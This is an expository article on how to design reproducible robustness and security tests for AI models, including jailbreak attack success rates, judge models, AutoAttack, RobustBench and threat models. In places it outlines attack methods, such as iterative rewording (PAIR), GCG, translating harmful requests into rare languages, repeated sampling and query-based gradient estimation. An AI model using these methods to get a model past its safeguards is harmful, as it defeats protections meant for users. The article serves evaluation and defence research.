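# Standard test procedures for the robustness and security of AI models

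## What a standard test procedure is, and what it means for results to be reproducible

A standard test procedure is a written set of steps, materials, settings and scoring rules that different laboratories can follow to measure the same property of the same thing. Engineers have long had such procedures for properties like the flash point of a fuel or the fluoride content of water. Procedures for AI models are still being developed, and they mainly cover robustness and security. Robustness is how far a model keeps its correct or intended behaviour when its inputs change, by accident or by design. Testers examine security by choosing inputs that might make the model fail.

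Two published results for the same model show why standard test procedures are needed. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies and gave them to Llama 2 7B Chat, a language model Meta released in 2023. They reported an attack success rate of 31%. This rate is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that count as successful under some scoring rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave the same requests to the same model and got 83%. Neither test used any disguise or trick in the wording.

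A buyer who saw only the two percentages could not tell whether the groups had used different versions of the model, different attacks, different settings or different scoring. In this case the main cause is known. Chu and colleagues took one answer per request, while Chouldechova and colleagues took 50 at a very high temperature (the setting that controls how random each word choice is) and counted a request as a success if any answer passed. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a different judge to score the answers, although they expected the two judges to mostly agree. Extra attempts alone can greatly raise the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

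The scoring method can affect results as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacked Llama 2 with PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target answers it. The success rate over 50 requests was 88% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 60% when a trained classifier decided, and 8% when a language model graded the answers for refusal, detail and plausibility. The three procedures also selected which answer to score in different ways, so differences in judging may not fully explain the gap in success rates.

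A buyer who reads the full papers may still not learn how the attack success rate was calculated. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that authors often define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code.

### Components, systems and levels of testing

A component is a part of an AI system that a laboratory can test alone, such as Llama 2, a filter that screens users' messages, or a filter that checks the model's answers. The full system, as deployed, consists of the model, its instructions, filters, tools and data sources, and the people who use it.

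A laboratory can run both robustness tests and security tests on a component, and the two overlap. In a typical robustness test, the laboratory applies a specified change, such as noise in an image or a reworded question, and counts how often the model still answers correctly. In a security test, a person or a program searches for an input that achieves the attacker's goal. The result depends on how good the search is, and it means little without a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have.

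Software testers divide their work into levels, stages that usually come in a set order and deal with different risks. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), extends this scheme to the testing of AI systems. Standards bodies publish a technical specification when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full international standard. The specification keeps the four levels of ordinary software testing and adds two that are specific to AI, data quality and model testing.

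| Level | What the tester examines | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Code modules beneath the model | Does each piece of code work? |
| Data quality | The data that go into the model | Could poor data lead to a poor model? |
| Model | The AI model as a whole | Does it perform acceptably in its intended context? |
| Integration | Components joined together | Do they communicate and work together as specified? |
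| System | The complete system | Does the whole meet its requirements? |
| Acceptance | The complete system in users' hands | Do its users find it acceptable? |

Testers repeat the data-level and model-level tests for every model in the system, so a filter that is a trained model gets its own model test. Most of the tests relevant here are at the model level. A whole language model counts as a "component" here, although software testers often use the word for a small unit of code.

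A test of one component cannot establish how safe the whole product is. A buyer cannot infer from an 83% rate for the bare model how often a product built on it will give a harmful answer, because a filter may catch most of them. A low rate does not show that the product is safe either, because a tool or data source may give attackers another way in. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give the example of a model that predicts when equipment will fail. Most of the risk comes from how operators read the prediction, how maintenance schedules change and how false alarms affect trust, none of which a test of the model alone would detect.

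### Two meanings of "reproducible"

Machine learning researchers usually call a result reproducible when someone else can get it again by running the original code. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery defines reproducibility as a different team getting the same result with the same experimental setup. The US National Academies define it in terms of using the original data and code. However, *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares definitions from six contexts and finds them incompatible.

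In measurement science, reproducibility is a form of precision, the closeness of agreement between test results under stated conditions. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* treats repeatability and reproducibility as the two extremes of precision. Repeatability is the agreement a laboratory gets when it holds everything constant. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), which applies the international metrology vocabulary to machine learning, lists the conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when some or all of those conditions change, as they do when another laboratory runs the test. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes an intermediate precision, where the location and procedure stay the same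 but staff, calibrations or equipment may change over a long period. This applies, for example, when a laboratory repeats a model test six months later on new hardware.

From here on, "reproducible" is used in the measurement sense, meaning that different laboratories that follow the same procedure on the same component get results that agree within a stated margin. Rerunning code is worthwhile, but it is a weak check on a test result because the second laboratory repeats any mistakes the first one made. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic before sending them. They read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A script that looks only for refusal phrases can count such answers as successful attacks, and every laboratory that runs the script will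 repeat the error.

The measurement meaning also suits the needs of people who rely on test results. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for drafting of standards suitable for use for conformity assessment* (1994) states that the supplier, the purchaser and an independent body should each be able to apply such a standard. It also states that test methods should give repeatable and reproducible results, so that results obtained under defined conditions are comparable.

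Results must also be comparable, which reproducibility does not guarantee. Ten laboratories might all reproduce both Chu's 31% and the 83%, yet nobody could use the two figures to rank anything, because one is a rate for single attempts and the other a rate for the best of 50. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. For a meaningful comparison, they require that the two quantities be worth comparing and that each test validly measure its quantity.

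Validity is separate from agreement between laboratories. In a deliberately absurd example from the same paper, a tester defines unsafe behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". Laboratories would agree almost perfectly on the count, but it would not measure safety. ISO similarly distinguishes precision from trueness, which is how close the average result is to a true or accepted reference value. Most AI security tests have no obvious reference value.

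### What a complete procedure contains

ASTM International is a standards body that publishes test methods for materials and products. *Form and Style for ASTM Standards* (2022), which sets strict rules for writing these methods, defines a test method as "a definitive procedure that produces a test result". Its headings can be used for AI tests with little change. The table lists the eight parts of a complete procedure, with the nearest ASTM heading for each and an example from a jailbreak test, in which the tester tries to get a model to do something it would normally refuse.

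| Part | Nearest ASTM heading | Example for a jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Item under test | Test Specimens | The exact model version and its standing instructions |
| Quantity measured | Scope | Share of the listed requests with at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts |
| Materials | Apparatus; Reagents and Materials | The requests, the attack software, the judge model and its version |
| Settings | Preparation of Apparatus; Conditioning | Temperature, other sampling settings, maximum answer length |
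| Steps | Procedure | Order of work, when an attack stops, what to do with empty answers |
| Scoring | Calculation or Interpretation of Results | The judge's instructions, the threshold for success, the rule for combining attempts |
| Error statement | Precision and Bias | Expected spread within and between laboratories, known errors of the judge |
| Report form | Report | Figures to give and departures from the procedure to declare |

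In practice, the settings row covers more than it appears to. For Llama 2 alone, Nguyen and colleagues list a temperature of 0.8, two limits on which words the model may choose from, a repetition penalty and the span of text it covers, a context length of 2,048 and a random seed of 0.

ASTM makes the error statement mandatory, but it need not contain numbers. For a pass/fail test, the writers may instead explain why they have none. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Defining the Test Result of a Test Method* points out that writers must also define the test result exactly before they can say how precise it is. An attack success rate with no stated number of attempts would not meet this requirement.

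Some of the older rules for drafting standards suit AI well. In 1994, ISO/IEC told committees to avoid phrases like "of adequate strength" and to fix the order of tests where it can affect results. If only one source supplied a piece of equipment, committees were to specify it in enough detail for every laboratory to do comparable testing. A judge model that a single company offers over the internet is such equipment, and a laboratory may be unable to inspect it or keep the old version.

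### Benchmarks, management standards and guidance

People often use the word "standard" for AI testing documents that are not test procedures. A benchmark supplies test items and a way to compute a score. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, also standardises the judge, which removes one source of disagreement. But according to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), it does not settle which variant of an attack to run. The same paper cites earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which the system prompt, the chat template (the format that wraps each message), the attacking model and the attack budget each materially changed the success rate. Two laboratories can therefore run different tests with the same benchmark. A benchmark becomes a test procedure when someone fixes those choices and states the error in the results.

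A management standard covers how an organisation is run. It may require the organisation to track hazards, assign responsibility for them and keep records. An organisation can do all of this well without producing any figures that another laboratory could check.

Guidance offers advice without fixed steps. An ASTM guide, for instance, gives information or options without recommending a particular course of action. The ISO/IEC specification on testing AI systems is between guidance and a procedure. It has binding requirements for test processes and documentation, but testers choose their approach according to the risks they identify, so two laboratories could both follow it and attack the same model in different ways.

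In ASTM's scheme, what counts as a good enough result belongs in a specification, which sets requirements and names the test methods for checking them. Keeping requirements separate from test methods is sensible for AI, because the same procedure can then serve users with different tolerances. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

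### Why AI strains the usual model of a test

ISO notes that tests on presumably identical items, in presumably identical circumstances, do not generally give identical results, and it attributes this to random errors that no laboratory can fully control. But its method also assumes that every laboratory measures the identical item in exactly the same way. Both parts of that assumption are harder to meet when the item is an AI model.

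Language models' outputs vary from run to run, even with the same input and nominally the same configuration. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 harmful requests once each, without any attack, no answer counted as a success under any of the three scoring procedures. When they sent each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default of the software they used, half of the requests had at least one success according to the language-model grader, and all of them did according to the search for refusal phrases. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, so the 100% in particular reflects the scoring method more than the danger. A laboratory can suppress much of the variation by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions, but Bisconti and Galisai point out that such test conditions often differ from those of real use.

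A model's behaviour also depends on its training data and on the test items. A small shift in the test data can cause a large drop in performance, so laboratories that each collect their own "similar" items may measure different things. Developers also update models frequently, so a laboratory that tests a hosted model in March may find a different one at the same address in June. Llama 2 is old, but anyone can download its weights, so two groups can be sure that they tested the same model.

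For these reasons, Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard cannot require identical outputs and should instead define reproducibility as how stable the measured property remains under controlled variation. They suggest that a laboratory take a baseline measurement with fixed seeds and versions, then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use and report how much the result changes across repeated runs and different hardware.

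How much the settings of a test can vary without changing its result depends on what the test measures. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers per prompt from Llama 2 chat models at each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts climbed as temperature rose. This happened because a higher temperature gave many prompts a small chance of success where they had practically none before, and small chances add up over 49 attempts. A procedure that counts the best of many attempts therefore has to control temperature much more tightly than one that counts single attempts.

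The margin has to be estimated from data, preferably from several laboratories that run the same procedure on the same model. Without a margin, even a careful result is hard to use. Suppose a contract allows a single-attempt success rate of at most 35%, and a laboratory reports 31%. If other competent laboratories could just as well have reported anything from 25% to 37%, the buyer does not yet know whether the model meets the contract.

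## How tests without a common procedure have misled

Researchers testing image classifiers ran into incomparable results well before chatbots were widely used. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "deer" or "truck". By 2013, researchers had shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make such a model choose the wrong class. Other groups responded with defences, usually new ways of training the model or of cleaning the picture before the model sees it. They reported the defended model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly under the worst change within a stated limit. For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a common limit is a change of at most 8 steps to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

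Many of the published figures were far too high, and similar faults have since turned up in tests of language models.

### Why a weak attack gives a high score

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a model of useful size, because a tester would have to rule out every permitted change to every picture. Testers run an attack instead, a program that searches for a change that makes the model err. If the search succeeds, the picture is certainly a failure. If it does not, either the model is robust on that picture or the attack missed something, and the tester cannot tell which. In other words:

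measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of pictures on which the attack missed an existing failure

The last term is never negative, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the model's robustness. A weak or badly tuned attack raises that figure, so it depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model.

Even a test that tries many random changes can miss a fault that an attacker may find by searching deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

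Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how the model's output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. Some defences spoil the gradient, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. The attack then finds few or no pixel changes that fool the model, although such changes still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and measured how much published robustness depended on it.

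### The 2018 re-examination

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences from papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading venue, had accepted for 2018. The papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that the defences were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. The team attacked each defence within the limit set by its own paper, so any lower robustness they measured would count against the paper's claim. Seven of the defences depended on obfuscated gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly.

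Some of the drops in accuracy were very large. Thermometer encoding is a defence that recodes pixel values. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked pictures, and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues first reran the original attack and also got 80%. Their own attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. PixelDefend, a defence that uses a second model to clean each picture, fell from 46% to 9%. A defence that randomly resizes and pads photographs from ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures, fell from 32.8% to zero.

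In several cases the original testers had stopped too soon. One group had tried only a single-step attack. The group that proposed random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Two of the nine defences held up, both forms of adversarial training. The better known, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but all had passed peer review. A reader who compared the claimed figures would have preferred the 80% defence to the 47% one.

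### The 2019 checklist

Athalye, Carlini and seven other researchers then published a checklist for people who evaluate defences. They asked anyone proposing a defence to state a threat model and then try as hard as possible to break the defence with attacks designed for it. They argued that running existing attacks at their default settings was not enough, because other researchers had tuned those attacks against older defences. They called the paper a living document, invited others to improve it, and said that it could not settle how every evaluation should be done.

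The checklist left the choice and tuning of attacks to the tester, who had usually also invented the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a protocol that works reliably without being retuned for each defence.

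### AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. Three use full access to the model, and the fourth uses only its output scores. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds, so a defence that stops one kind of search must still withstand the others.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models from recent papers, and for 48 of them they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that needed much more computation. Some of the papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but hardly a drop of 30 points.

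The corrections also changed which defences looked best. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at the limit of 8 steps in 255. The table shows five of them, with their rank among the 25 before and after the corrections.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Rank | With AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
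| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 24 | 0.00% | 25 |

Anyone who had chosen a defence from the reported figures would have picked one of the weaker models on the list.

The last row also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of attack. One of AutoAttack's four components, run alone against this model, left its accuracy at 89.48%, so a tester who used only that attack could have reported the model as one of the most robust classifiers ever built. Two of the other components each reduced its accuracy to zero.

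AutoAttack produced lower robustness figures than the original evaluations because its attacks adjust automatically to the model and fail in different ways. Croce and Hein kept its computation close to the average of those evaluations, so more computing does not explain the difference.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, but in one case a proof also gives a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues had trained a model that recognises handwritten digits in a way that let them prove its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true figure lies between two bounds that are 0.64 percentage points apart. Few AI security tests have a reference value this good, and most defended models have no comparable proof.

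### RobustBench, and what it left out

A fixed set of attacks is more useful when the same people run it on everyone's models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations. The organisers fix the pictures and the permitted change to them, and they run AutoAttack independently of the people who submit models.

The DEEPSEC benchmark combined many attacks and defences, but it averaged the results across attacks when it should have taken the worst one. RobustML, a website that collected claims about defences, had no baseline attack. It relied on volunteers to try to break each defence, and they did not try often enough.

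RobustBench requires every model to be tested with AutoAttack and also accepts results from outside attacks. Its leaderboard shows each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in the original paper, the two figures differ by at most 0.06 points. This small gap is encouraging, but the lower figures came from the developers' own tests, which included AutoAttack, so they are not fully independent.

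The organisers also added a warning to AutoAttack after it overestimated the robustness of one defence. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for their defence, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.5%. One of AutoAttack's four attacks sees only the model's output scores, and it lowered accuracy much more than the three with full access to the model, which should not happen if those three are working properly. When Croce and colleagues reran this attack with 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three.

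The procedure is reliable partly because its scope is narrow. RobustBench excludes classifiers that give attackers no usable gradient, behave randomly, or run an optimisation loop on each picture. The organisers argued that no standard test worked well across such defences, but accepted that leaving them out could bias the leaderboard. Croce and Hein had tried AutoAttack on nine randomised set-ups and got lower robustness figures than reported for all of them, but the true figures may be much lower still.

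The leaderboard also covers a narrow range of data. By my count from its published totals, about three quarters of the original entries are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images.

RobustBench's adversarial tests cover only small pixel changes, so they do not measure what happens when someone rotates an object or puts a sticker on it. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. A bad score is more informative, since according to Carlini and colleagues, a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly also fail against more realistic attacks.

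The RobustBench leaderboard is still in use, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. *VanillaBench* adds the accuracy of ordinary undefended models for comparison, which RobustBench lacks. Outside adversarial robustness, there is much less agreement on how to test. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note that robustness evaluations still differ in their attacks, severity, datasets, metrics and acceptance criteria, which makes results hard to compare.

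### The same fault in language models

Researchers testing language models usually report the attack success rate, so a weak attack makes a model look robust by producing a low rate rather than a high robust accuracy. The rate also depends on what the attacker asks for, how many attempts count and who scores the answers. Each of these factors has led to errors in published comparisons.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, an established automated attack. They scored one answer per request for GCG, but drew 392 answers per request for their own method and scored the most promising one. Because GCG had far fewer attempts, the 58-point gap does not show which attack is better.

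Chouldechova and colleagues achieved an 83% success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat by plain repetition, which raises a similar doubt about more elaborate attacks. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 of these on the same model, counting the best of about 50 attempts. The most successful reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the elaborate attacks' success may have come from trying about 50 times.

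Chouldechova and colleagues also read the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the requests were about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of these, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model gets a worse security score on such a list for answering permitted questions.

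Errors by the judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be:

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × a + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − a)

In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, whereas it catches 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already noticed uneven errors with real models. Their judges often mistook one kind of safe answer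 from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues took their cases from well-cited papers, so the cases show that influential work contains these faults, but not how common the faults are.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested how much small technical choices matter. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in six set-ups, any of which a careful researcher might have chosen. The first row of the table is the starting point, and each other row changes one thing.

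| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict filter on attack text, standard number format | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Filter from a common GCG implementation | 78% |
| Filter that also allows unusual characters | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Differences of a few points could be chance, but removing the system message cut the rate by 30 points. In a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, mishandling a single blank-space symbol lowered the success rate by 28%. The mistake is hard to catch because the symbol often disappears when the software converts the model's output to readable text.

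Beyer and colleagues also had two widely used judges score the same 5,269,564 answers. The success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

The tone of an answer can affect a judge model's verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied 11 judge models and found that when the models judged which source was safer, apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges were not consistently better. Combining several judges reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

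### The objection that standards come too early

A standard based on such immature methods might lock in bad ones, and the history of image classifiers gives this objection some support. Athalye and colleagues observed that once researchers routinely tested against gradient-based attacks, new defences appeared that seemed to resist those attacks but were not robust. They listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that others began to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. DEEPSEC shows that a shared benchmark can also be badly designed.

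Beyer and colleagues favour more standardisation but also give further arguments against it. Large compulsory test sets would raise costs and could shut out smaller research groups. Language is ambiguous, so a fully consistent definition of a successful attack may not exist. Researchers are already improving their judges step by step, and other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly despite flawed measures.

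Image researchers had no standard test and still used poor methods. Each group chose its own, and some published robustness figures were more than 30 points too high. AutoAttack corrected many of them, though Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack. RobustBench then made revision part of the procedure. Its organisers accept lower figures from outside attacks, promise to readmit excluded defences if a reliable test for them appears, and say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation.

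It is less clear how well the promise to replace a standard test works. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposed choosing the set of attacks automatically instead of by hand, yet *VanillaBench* still describes RobustBench as a leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. Perhaps no other test has met the conditions for replacing AutoAttack, or perhaps a familiar test is hard to replace.

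Image researchers also had an advantage that testers of language models lack, because every test picture has a correct label. Anyone can check whether an attack within the limit succeeded, and the lowest valid robust accuracy is always the closest to the truth. By contrast, a higher attack success rate on a language model may come from a better attack or from a judge that counts more answers as harmful. Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless answers. A leaderboard for language models would have to standardize the requests, the number of attempts and the judge before publishing the worst result anyone has found.

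## Defining what is tested, against what, and by which measure

RobustBench's organisers could publish one ranking because they had fixed the images, the permitted change and the attack for everyone. A laboratory that tests a language model or a filter usually has to make these choices itself. Before it writes any test steps, it has to state what it is testing, what the item should withstand, and which number will express the result.

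### The boundary of the item under test

A laboratory that agrees to test "the model" could test several things. It could load only the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and send requests without further instructions. It could add the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer uses in the product, and also the filters that screen requests and answers. The choice can change the result a great deal, as Beyer and colleagues showed by removing the system prompt.

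The same weights can behave differently under different software and number formats, so naming the weights does not fully define the item either. In a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) warns that adapting a network to particular hardware can affect its robustness, and recommends checking afterwards that the network still meets its thresholds. A description of the item should therefore include the number format, the software version and, for a language model, the chat template.

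The item should also behave in the test as it does in normal use. The European standards body ETSI, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), tells testers to make sure that a system has no special behaviour for passing the test. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to recognise well-known adversarial examples (inputs crafted to mislead a model) but leave it weak against new ones.

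Some components should hand control to a person when they receive an unusual input, which counts as a way to achieve robustness under ISO/IEC's draft. The laboratory should measure how reliably such a component detects unusual inputs and report whether the test included the person's response.

### From component results to a system result

In a hypothetical test, a laboratory sends 1,000 attacks to a model without filters, and the model complies with 100 (10%). The laboratory then sends the same attacks to an input filter, which misses 50 (5%). An attack gets through the combined system only if the filter misses it and the model complies.

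Multiplying 10% by 5% gives 0.5%, or five attacks. That answer is right only if the filter does equally well on the attacks that work against the model and on the rest. The correct calculation is:

system success rate = share of attacks the model complies with × share of *those* attacks that the filter misses

If all 50 attacks that the filter misses are among the 100 that work against the model, the filter misses half of the effective attacks, and 5% of all attacks succeed against the whole system. If none of the 50 are among the 100, no attack succeeds. The two component results are therefore compatible with any attack success rate from 0% to 5% for the whole system.

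There is reason to expect some overlap, because many filters are themselves trained models, and ETSI notes that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different designs and training data. A request in a rare language, for example, might defeat both the filter and the model's own training to refuse. But overlap can be low, as when a request is so heavily disguised that it gets past the filter but the model cannot understand it either.

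The 5% ceiling applies only to those 1,000 attacks. An attacker can write new requests designed to pass both parts of the combined system, and a larger share of these may succeed.

With little extra work, the laboratory can record both outcomes for every attack and count the cases in which both parts fail. To test a filter that reads the model's answers, the laboratory should use harmful answers from that model, since another model's answers may be easier or harder to catch. Attacking the assembled system is better still. ETSI agrees that security testing does not end with the component, but its report does not cover testing components together.

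### The threat model and NIST's vocabulary

A filter's 5% miss rate also depends on who is attacking it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy to help laboratories describe attackers more consistently. The latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the life cycle stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

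The draft of 9 November 2026 refers to "SI systems", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", according to the bulletin announcing it (NIST, 2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that an order of 29 September made this the federal government's preferred term for AI. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order uses SI for what US law already defines as artificial intelligence, but also starts work on a new legal definition. The term does not mean that the systems are more intelligent than people. The previous edition (NIST, 2025) uses "AI systems". A laboratory can treat the two terms as equivalent for now, but should name the edition it follows, especially as NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

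The draft covers evasion attacks, in which someone changes the input to a finished model to get a wrong output, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data that a model learns from. It also covers attempts to extract private information or to abuse the system for a harmful purpose. NIST's new edition concentrates on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running software, and adds an index of attacks on them. People who write test procedures can refer to an entry in the index instead of inventing a name for an attack.

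The table shows how two laboratories might write their threat models. NIST has no separate heading for budget, but a test procedure needs one.

| Element | Jailbreak test of a hosted chat model | Evasion test of an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | After deployment | After deployment |
| Goal | Get an answer that the developer's policy forbids | Make the model choose any wrong class |
| Knowledge | Sees only the text of the answers | Has the weights and can compute gradients |
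| Capabilities | Writes user messages but cannot alter the system prompt | Changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps in 255 |
| Budget | 100 attempts per request | One run of AutoAttack per picture |

Testers should specify whether the attacker's goal is any wrong output or a particular one. ETSI calls an attack targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong output, such as a classifier labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error, so it is easier, and the success rates of the two types are not comparable.

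ETSI sorts attacks into those that need full knowledge of the model's internals and those that need none. An attacker can partly make up for a lack of knowledge by making more queries. ETSI (2024) describes ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from outputs alone. It raises one input value slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the two outputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a full estimate would take 6,144 queries. ZOO reduces this number by working on a random selection of values. An attacker who sees only the predicted class, without scores, needs a different search method, so a test procedure should state exactly what the model returns.

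The query budget should be a number, such as "at most 5,000 queries per picture", because ratings like "low" and "high" are easily confused. ETSI's report, for example, rates the query efficiency of Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of a picture, as low in a table and high in the text.

### Formulas for robustness

Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, y the correct answer, d a change to the input, and N the number of test items. The limit on the size of the change is ε. Four common measures are then:

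accuracy under random perturbation = average, over the N items, of the probability that f(x + d) = y when d is random

robust accuracy = number of items for which f(x + d) = y for every d of size at most ε, divided by N

certified robust accuracy = number of items for which a proof shows that f(x + d) = y for every d of size at most ε, divided by N

attack success rate = number of attack goals achieved at least once in K attempts, divided by the number of attack goals

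A model can have high accuracy under random perturbation but low robust accuracy. Suppose one in every thousand permitted changes to each picture fools the model. Its accuracy under random perturbation is 99.9%, but its robust accuracy is zero, because every picture has at least one permitted change that fools the model.

"Size" also needs a definition, and ETSI lists three common ones. The L0 norm counts how many values changed, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. If an attacker changes one pixel value by 3 and another by 4, the L0, L2 and L∞ sizes are 2, 5 and 4. The limit on size is essential. The Carlini/Wagner attack, as ETSI describes it, has no upper bound on the change and so always finds an adversarial example, which means that a 100% success rate without a limit is evidence of almost nothing about the model.

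Documents define "perturbation" differently. ETSI defines it as a modification without meaning, such as noise. ISO/IEC's draft also includes changes in lighting, weather and accent, and some changes to a picture's meaning. A test procedure should therefore list the changes it permits.

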